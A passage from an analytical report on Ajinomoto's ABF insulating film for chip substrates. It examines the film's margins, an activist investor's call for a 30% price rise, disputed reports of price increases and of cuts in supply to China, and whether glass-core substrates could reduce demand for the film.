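| 2024 | 61 | 28 | 45% |
| 2025 | 77 | 40 | 53% |
| 2026 | 101 | 55 | 54% |

A margin above 50% is unusually high for a material supplier. Palliser estimates that the business's return on invested capital is also above 50%, compared with 6 to 19% for five other companies in the same supply chain, including Ibiden, Unimicron and Nittobo. Returns that high normally attract competitors. The film has been on sale since 1999 and rivals still have only a few percent of the market, so the barriers to entry must be strong.

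The rise in the margin is weaker evidence that Ajinomoto has been charging more. Sales and profit both fell by ¥9 billion in the year to March 2024, so costs stayed at about ¥33 billion and are evidently mostly fixed in the short run. When sales grow, much of the extra revenue becomes profit even if prices don't change. Quartr also attributes the margin's rise from 30% in the year to March 2019 to a shift towards more expensive grades.

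### How much a 30% price rise would add to a GPU

Palliser Capital, which describes itself as one of Ajinomoto's 25 largest shareholders, thinks Ajinomoto charges far too little for the film. In a published plan, it demands that Ajinomoto report the film business separately, raise film prices by more than 30% and restructure frozen foods. It argues that the plan could lift the share price by over 70%. In the disclaimer to its March 2026 presentation, Palliser warns readers not to regard the presentation as neutral.

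The central argument for a price rise is that the customer would barely notice it. Palliser estimates that a substrate makes up less than 1% of the price of an AI GPU and that the film makes up about 10% of the substrate's cost, so the film is less than 0.1% of the GPU's price. A Blackwell GPU priced at $30,000 to $40,000 would therefore contain less than $30 to $40 of film, and a 30% rise in the film's price would add less than $9 to $12.

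A second, somewhat higher estimate comes from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, as reported in Mujtaba's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%*. The newspaper calculated that a 30% rise in film prices would raise substrate prices by 3 to 6%, which implies that film makes up 10 to 20% of the substrate's price. At 20%, the limits double to $60 to $80 of film and $18 to $24 of extra cost. Both amounts are trivial next to the price of the GPU.

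But substrate makers, rather than chip companies, usually buy the film, and its price matters more to them. Mujtaba gives their expected gross margins for 2026 as 22 to 30%. If a substrate sells for $100 and costs $75 to make, including $7.50 of film, a 30% rise in the film's price adds $2.25 to the cost. That would cut the maker's gross profit by 9% if it couldn't pass the increase on to customers. It probably could in a shortage, but in a slump it would have a good reason to try Sekisui's film.

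A 30% price rise would bring Ajinomoto about ¥30 billion, based on sales in the year to March 2026. Nearly all of it would be profit, raising the profit of the business by 55% and that of the whole group by about 17%.

### Why Ajinomoto holds back

In June 2026 Nakamura rejected raising prices merely because the company could. One reason, according to Digital Today, was that the film contains no copper foil or glass fibre, so Ajinomoto can't point to the rising costs that other suppliers cite. Another was that an unexplained increase could damage relations with customers. He also warned that too high a price could encourage technologies that avoid the film. 이 reports the same argument from Nakamura's interview with the Wall Street Journal on 12 June and describes it as a concern with how long the monopoly lasts.

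A customer might pay for an alternative because it no longer trusts its only supplier, even though Palliser's arithmetic suggests that nobody would redesign a $30,000 GPU to save $12. Ajinomoto's joint development work also depends on customers sharing their plans years in advance, and they would have less reason to do so if the company used its position against them. Restraint may therefore be more profitable in the long run, though Ajinomoto gives up a lot of money in the meantime.

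Custom may also be a factor. An earlier Digital Today article says Japanese materials makers are usually reluctant to raise prices without a shortage or a sharp rise in costs. It cites Jukan Choi, an analyst at Citrini Research, who expects pressure for higher prices to build once chip companies use film faster than Ajinomoto can make it.

### Did prices rise in 2026?

Reports conflict on whether Ajinomoto is raising prices. In May, DIGITIMES reported that Ajinomoto had told substrate makers it would raise prices by 30% from the third quarter of 2026, and that Taiwanese makers had confirmed this. Mujtaba, drawing on Commercial Times, described a rise of at least 30% as a market rumour. In June, according to 이, Nakamura said that the company had not raised prices and would not do so just because it could. TechNews' *味之素拒漲價 SpaceX 投資明星：AI 瓶頸交易退燒* (2026) reported this as a refusal to raise prices.

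The two accounts can both be true if read literally. An increase due in July would not yet have taken effect in June, and Nakamura left open the possibility of raising prices for other reasons. Digital Today notes that some of the organic solvents Ajinomoto uses were becoming more expensive, and that tensions in the Middle East could cause shortages of resin ingredients and fillers.

The company's later forecasts are better evidence. In Ajinomoto's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from 6 August, head of investor relations Masataka Kaji said that April to June sales of functional materials were 150%, and profit 170%, of their levels a year earlier. He credited strong demand for film in AI servers and networks, and a better product mix. These results predate the supposed price increase, so they show how quickly profit can grow without one.

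An analyst from Mizuho Securities then pointed out that the company's new forecast implied sales of ¥87.5 billion over the following nine months, against ¥79.2 billion a year earlier, a rise of 10%. If prices had gone up by 30% in July, this forecast would imply that the company would sell about 15% less by volume. Yet Kaji said that demand from July to September remained very robust. He also called the forecast conservative, but even a cautious company would be unlikely to leave out a large price rise already in force.

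In November the company raised its forecast for the group's business profit again, to ¥8 billion above August's, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) investor relations material*. Strength in functional materials was partly offset by frozen foods. A 30% price increase on ¥87.5 billion of sales would have added about ¥26 billion, nearly all of it profit, so the rest of the group's outlook would have had to worsen by about ¥18 billion for the forecast to rise by only ¥8 billion. The 43.1% jump in half-year net profit reported in dpa-AFX's *Ajinomoto H1 Earnings Climb 43.1%, Raises FY Outlook* (2026) isn't evidence of a higher film price either, because tax effects from absorbing Ajinomoto Fine-Techno into the parent company contributed to it.

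Ajinomoto therefore almost certainly did not impose a general 30% price increase from July. It may have charged some customers more, passed on the cost of solvents or set high prices for new grades. The notices that Taiwanese makers reportedly confirmed could have been about one of these narrower increases, or about an increase that Ajinomoto later dropped. Ajinomoto's share price fell after the November results, evidently because some investors had hoped for more. Morningstar's *2802*, a research page named after the company's stock code, called the fall overdone.

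### The reported cut in sales to China

In August 2026, James reported in Tom's Hardware that Ajinomoto had told customers in mainland China it would cut their supply of film by 30%. A day earlier, Li (2026) had called the film the latest pressure point in China's drive for self-reliance in chips, in *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film*. It is unclear where the story of the cut originated, and James presents it as a report rather than an announcement. Ajinomoto is not known to have confirmed the cut, and no Japanese government order is known to have prompted it.

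A general shortage is an unlikely explanation. Two months earlier Nakamura had said capacity would meet demand until 2030, and the company could still add shifts. If film had been scarce everywhere, customers in Taiwan and Japan should also have faced cuts. A shortage of one advanced grade is more plausible, since Ajinomoto might then favour its largest customers and those it develops film with, few of which are in mainland China.

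The case for a political motive rests mainly on timing. James notes that the reported cut followed Chinese restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. The trade dispute also extended to chip materials. *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reported in September that China had imposed deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used in making chips. But the deposits came after the reported film cut and applied to a different product. A Japanese export licence requirement for the film, or a cut that applied only to certain Chinese companies, would be much stronger evidence of government involvement.

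Ajinomoto's results can't show whether the cut happened. If mainland customers bought a tenth of its film, a 30% cut would reduce its total volume by 3%, and growth elsewhere would easily hide that. The report of the cut could also be wrong or exaggerated, as the report of a 30% price rise probably was. A politically motivated cut is possible but unproven.

Even a real cut would do little direct harm to Nvidia or AMD, whose main substrate suppliers operate largely in Japan and Taiwan. It would hurt substrate makers in mainland China, including the Austrian company AT&S, which has a plant in Chongqing. Chinese film makers could not quickly replace the lost supply. If they supply 5% of the country's needs and Ajinomoto the rest, a 30% cut would remove 28.5% of the film China uses, and domestic output would have to grow almost sevenfold to fill the gap. But a shortage would force substrate makers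 to run trials of Chinese film that they would otherwise avoid, and Chinese film makers need those trials more than anything else to improve.

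## Judging whether glass substrates can replace the film

A glass-core substrate has a sheet of solid glass in the middle instead of glass cloth set in resin. News reports usually call it a "glass substrate", which wrongly suggests that the whole board is glass. The layers of copper wiring above and below the core still need insulation between them, and most published designs use ABF or a similar film. A successful glass core would therefore threaten makers of low-expansion glass cloth well before it threatened Ajinomoto.

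### What insulates the wiring on a glass core

*Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which glass replaces the resin core and thin insulating films still separate the wiring. According to SEMI and GNC's *Glass Core Substrate* (2026), a market study by a chip-industry association and a research firm, the maker plates the first copper pattern directly onto the glass, then adds build-up film and copper in the usual way. A resin core also carries copper directly on its faces, so replacing it with glass doesn't remove any layers of film.

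Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology used ABF to glue together stacked sheets of glass. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Glass Substrates Gain Momentum*, their film had the same dielectric constant (Dk) and dissipation factor (Df) as Ajinomoto's GL grade.

Glass may even increase demand for film. In January 2026 Intel showed a prototype glass-core substrate measuring 78 × 77 mm with a 10-2-10 structure, as Wccftech's *Intel Showcases Glass Core Substrates With EMIB Advanced Packaging* reports. If each of the 20 build-up layers has one layer of film, the prototype contains about 1,200 cm² of it. Nvidia's Blackwell substrate is nearly the same size and contains about 720 cm². Intel hasn't said which insulator it used, and a prototype may have more layers than a product would. But a flatter, stiffer core is attractive mainly because it allows larger substrates with more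 wiring, which need more film.

The main alternative insulator is silicon dioxide, which chip factories already use. They etch trenches and holes into a thin layer of it, fill them with copper and polish the surface flat. John Lau of Unimicron argues that this method could produce finer wiring on glass than film allows, though he sees glass-core boards as a complement to resin-core boards, not a replacement. An interviewee named Weiner makes a stronger case in Electronics360, saying that organic film moves when it warms up, even on glass, which spoils the alignment between layers.

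A board made entirely this way would need no ABF, but it would be hard to make. Wide tracks for power and long-distance signals need a fairly thick insulator, and thick silicon dioxide is slow to deposit and tends to crack. A mixed board is more likely, with silicon dioxide around the finest wiring near the chip and film everywhere else. If silicon dioxide replaced two of the 16 film layers in a board like Rubin Ultra's, film use would fall by an eighth.

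### Why makers want glass

Resin cores expand much more than silicon when heated. Glassmakers can adjust the expansion of glass between about 3 and 10 parts per million per degree, and the low end nearly matches silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Glass substrate roadmaps examined* says this cuts warpage by about half compared with resin cores. Semiconductor Engineering also gives 50%, along with 35% better positional accuracy. Neither article ties its figures to a particular board or test, so they are only a rough guide.

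Halving the warpage helps, but not enough to offset the growth in substrate size. Because bow rises with the square of the length, a board with half the warpage can be only about 1.4 times as long before it bends as much as the old one. Rubin Ultra's long side is 1.9 times Blackwell's. Other things being equal, it would bow 3.75 times as much as Blackwell's resin-core substrate if it also had a resin core, and almost twice as much if it had a glass one.

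Glass is also stiff. *Numerical Investigation of Crack Suppression Strategies in Ultra-Thin Glass Substrates* (Le, Yoo and Choa, 2025) lists stiffnesses of 64 to 73 gigapascals for five types of glass, while resin cores are typically about half as stiff or less. Resistance to bending rises with the cube of thickness, so a core made of a material twice as stiff can be a fifth thinner and resist bending equally well. SEMI and GNC say a thinner core shortens the power path to the chip. A flat surface also helps with fine wiring, because the optics that print the pattern stay in focus across the panel. Semiconductor Engineering says glass makes tracks and gaps below 2 µm easier to achieve, while they are difficult to achieve on resin-core boards.

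The most widely repeated figures come from Intel, which in 2023 promised ten times as many connections in a given area and 50% less distortion of the printed pattern. Intel was promoting a future product, and actual packages may gain much less.

### Making the board, and where it breaks

To make holes in a glass substrate, the maker first fires a laser pulse through the glass at each point where a hole should go. The pulse leaves a damaged line of glass less than 1 µm wide, which hydrofluoric acid then dissolves faster than the glass around it. The ratio of the two speeds determines how narrow the hole can be. In a sheet 200 µm thick, acid entering from both faces has to travel 100 µm to meet in the middle. If it dissolves the line five times as fast as the surrounding glass, it also dissolves 20 µm of the wall on each side, and the hole ends up about 40 µm wide. At 100 times as fast, the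 hole could be about 2 µm wide. Semiconductor Engineering reports both ratios, the lower from the toolmaker Yield Engineering Systems and the higher from the laser company LPKF.

The laser and acid can leave tiny cracks in the walls of the holes. Because glass is transparent, engineers can look for these cracks with holotomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from how light passes through the material. *Nondestructive 3D Metrology of Through-Glass Via Geometry and Internal Wall Texture* (2026) uses the method to measure the shape and roughness of the holes without cutting the sample open.

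Checking a few samples isn't enough for volume production. Seo Cheong-su, who runs the Korean inspection company SD Optics, said in *유리기판 상용화, 불량 찾아 고치는 기술이 좌우* (권, 2026) that a factory must inspect millions of laser-processed points and repair the bad ones immediately. He sells inspection equipment, but the arithmetic supports him. If a panel has two million holes and makes 18 boards the size of Rubin Ultra's, the laser and acid can spoil only about one hole in two million for 95% of the boards to have no bad holes.

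**Copper.** Makers next plate the holes full of copper, again starting from a seed layer, and polish off the excess. Copper sticks poorly to smooth glass, so they first add an adhesion layer. Copper also expands about five times as much as the glass that best matches silicon, so repeated heating and cooling can pull the copper away from the hole's wall or crack the glass between neighbouring holes. IEEE.tv's *Reliability of Advanced Glass Packages*, a notice for a talk, names both as key risks. Cameras can find many of the cracks, but copper that has separated from the wall may show up only as a change in electrical resistance after temperature cycling, or when engineers slice the board open.

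During build-up, the maker adds film and copper to both sides of the glass. As the film cools after baking, it shrinks much more than the glass and pulls on it near the edge. Le and colleagues simulated this on a 510 × 515 mm panel of borosilicate glass 210 µm thick, with a small crack already in its edge. With Ajinomoto's GX92 film, the risk of the crack growing became significant at three wiring layers per side, and at four the stress was enough to make it grow. They assumed the glass was wet, which makes it crack far more easily. This is a sensible precaution because cutting and cleaning both use water.

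Rubin Ultra has about eight film layers per side, so four is too few for the chips that most need glass. But the choice of film makes a large difference. A crack grows by releasing energy stored in the stretched film, and that energy is roughly proportional to

E × (α_film − α_glass)²

where E is the film's stiffness and α is thermal expansion. With the values that Le and colleagues list, GL102 stores 57% as much energy as GX92, and GZ41 only 40%. This simple estimate ignores the copper, but it agrees with their full simulation, in which GL102 and GZ41 both stayed below the cracking threshold at four layers and GZ41 did best.

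The type of glass also matters. Glasses that expand more when heated resist these cracks better because their expansion is closer to that of copper and the film, but they match silicon less closely. Unimicron's researchers also recommend a high-expansion glass, at 10 parts per million per degree, when the package goes on an ordinary circuit board. Makers may therefore have to give up some of the close match with silicon, one of the main arguments for glass, to prevent cracking.

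The last step, cutting the panel into separate boards, leaves small chips and cracks along the edges of the glass, where the film pulls hardest. The glass can then split open from the edge like the pages of a book. Engineers call this failure SeWaRe, from a Japanese expression for a split back. Inspectors can see large splits from the side, but smaller ones may grow only after more heating.

Sony's chip division has tried cutting the glass panel before build-up. It sets the pieces in a resin frame and then laminates the layers, so the final cut goes through resin instead of glass. This protects the edges but adds a difficult step, and Sony still has to improve the yield.

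Handling can break a glass panel at any stage, which destroys all the boards on it. Tom's Hardware, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that Absolics, a subsidiary of the Korean materials company SKC, broke hundreds of panels every couple of days in its early production runs.

### Reliability tests

Frank Wei and Andrew Frederick of Disco, a Japanese maker of cutting machines, tested how cutting affects strength. They used blades and lasers to cut borosilicate glass 125, 200 and 500 µm thick into squares of 5 and 15 mm. Some of the glass was bare, and some had build-up layers of two kinds laminated on both sides. Blades chipped the edges more than lasers did but left them smoother. SeWaRe appeared when the laminated layers reached the cut edge, and removing a strip of the layers there before cutting prevented it.

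This is encouraging because the fix needs little space. Le and colleagues recommend keeping copper-filled holes at least 300 µm from the edge, and a margin that wide would take up only 1.2% of a board the size of Rubin Ultra's. But a 15 mm square is much smaller than an AI substrate, so Disco's results don't prove that a 155 mm board would survive years of use.

*Comprehensive Failure Analysis and Mitigation of Glass Core Substrate Defects* (2026), presented in October, is more directly about AI server packages. The researchers added a soft buffer layer to reduce cracking between the copper-filled holes, and confirmed in tests with temperature cycling and with hot, damp air under pressure that it worked. They also identified safe combinations of expansion and stiffness for the build-up material. Boards within those limits had no cracks on the back after temperature cycling. The summary doesn't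 give the number of boards or cycles, so it shows that the faults can be fixed but not how reliable production boards would be.

Intel's evidence has the same weakness. Its account of a 2026 packaging conference, published in Semiconductor Engineering as *Packaging Technologies Redefine AI And HPC Scalability Limits At ECTC 2026*, says copper-filled holes survived "very harsh thermal cycling without failure" but gives no temperatures or cycle counts. Unimicron's researchers complained in 2025 that reliability problems caused by the glass core "are seldom discussed", according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 648 Unimicron Glass Core Substrates and Hybrid Bonding*.

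Ajinomoto's low-expansion grades are already strong candidates for use with glass. But a move to glass, like a new chip generation, requires new testing, which gives rival films a chance to compete.

### Production plans and missed dates

No commercial product used a glass-core substrate as of late August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

Absolics is probably the closest to selling a glass substrate, and also the furthest behind its original schedule. It first planned mass production at its factory in Covington, Georgia, for the first half of 2024, and later for 2026. In July 2026 SKC said a laboratory in Taiwan was testing samples with components embedded in the glass, and that results could arrive before the end of the year. In August Absolics decided to raise about ₩400 billion ($260 million), mainly for evaluation and customer qualification, according to 이데일리's *SKC 앱솔릭스, 4000억원 규모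 유상증자…글라스기판 상업화 자금 확보* (2026). 박 (2026) puts SKC's contribution at ₩281 billion in *SKC, 앱솔릭스에 2810억 원 출자…유리기판 상용화 '속도'*.

By 28 October SKC was still working on the reliability and yield of the embedded product. 고 (2026), in *SKC, 3분기 영업손실 496억원…“말레이 법인 4분기 흑자전환 전망*, adds that SKC was talking to customers about a trial of a simpler version, but for mobile communications rather than AI. The money makes continued development likely, but volume production in 2026 now looks very unlikely.

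Intel's target has moved less. In September 2023 Intel promised glass substrates for "the latter part of this decade", and reports now give a date of around 2030, the end of that period. TrendForce reported in May 2026 that Intel was making them only on a pilot line in Chandler, Arizona. A plant for volume production in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, was still speculation. Intel has begun licensing its patents, so another company could bring Intel's technology to market first.

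In July 2026 Samsung Electro-Mechanics formalised a ₩482 billion ($310 million) joint venture with Dongwoo Fine-Chem, a Korean subsidiary of Sumitomo Chemical, and it aims to start production in the second half of 2027. Hsiao (2026), in *Samsung Electro-Mechanics deepens AI supply-chain bet with new contracts*, also gives 2027 as the start date. LG Innotek, another Korean components maker, is using AI to tackle microcracks in glass substrates. Sherri Wang (2026), in *LG Innotek tackles glass substrate microcrack issue*, says forecasts and suppliers' plans increasingly point to about 2028 for the first glass-core production.

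SEMI and GNC also expect limited production from around 2028, starting with uses such as AI accelerators. They forecast growth of 67.2% a year from then until 2040, which would make the market almost 480 times larger. The forecast is a poor guide to 2040, but it does imply that sales in 2028 will be tiny. They also found that companies close to final assembly were more cautious than suppliers of glass and drilling equipment. The assemblers' view deserves more weight, because cracks caused in earlier steps often appear only once the board is nearly finished.

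### Other ways to use less film

Photosensitive insulators are polymers that a factory patterns with light, which can form all the holes in a layer at once and make them much smaller than laser-drilled holes usually are. *A Review of Polymer Dielectrics for Redistribution Layers* describes a package by the Japanese company Shinko Electric whose thin-film wiring has 2 µm tracks and gaps and 10 µm microvias. The package survived 1,000 temperature cycles and 150 hours of hot, damp air with a voltage applied. This is good evidence that thin polymer layers can be reliable, but AI packages use them mainly for the dense wiring just under the chips. EMSNow's *Glass Core vs. RDL Interposer Substrates* says that the versions of these layers now in production for AI sit on top of build-up substrates, so they add finer wiring but do not replace the film below. Some smaller packages have no build-up substrate,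 but they suit wearable devices and chips with fewer connections.

Another proposal, chip-on-wafer-on-PCB, would mount the chips and the silicon interposer that links them directly onto the circuit board. This would remove the substrate and could eliminate its film. But the board would need the fine wiring that the substrate now provides, perhaps with build-up film in its top layers. It would also have to stay flat under a very large piece of silicon, and a bad joint could ruin an entire server board. No company is publicly known to sell a leading AI accelerator built this way.

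Intel's EMIB-T method removes the interposer instead, and is likely to increase film use. It connects the chips with small silicon bridges inside the substrate. Intel has demonstrated packages of up to 120 × 120 mm, about 24% larger in area than Rubin Ultra's substrate.

### A test for any announced successor

A new product reduces the need for ABF only if it replaces the insulator between the substrate's wiring layers or removes those layers. TSMC's planned CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate) does neither. Its glass panels, 310 mm square, replace the round silicon wafer used in CoWoS, and a substrate still sits underneath. CoPoS is due in late 2028 or, according to IEEE's *Glass-Core Packaging and Its Reliability*, early 2029.

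The next test is whether a named customer has qualified the glass substrate for a particular chip. Samples, a working demonstration and a finished factory all come before that, and Absolics had a factory for years without a commercial product.

Finally, estimating how much film a glass line could replace requires both its yield and its volume. A line that processes 1,000 panels a month, with 18 Rubin Ultra-sized boards on each, would make about 173,000 good boards a year at 80% yield and 108,000 at 50%. That would replace 11 to 17% of the film needed for one million such substrates if the boards used no film, but none of it if they had glass cores and ordinary build-up layers.
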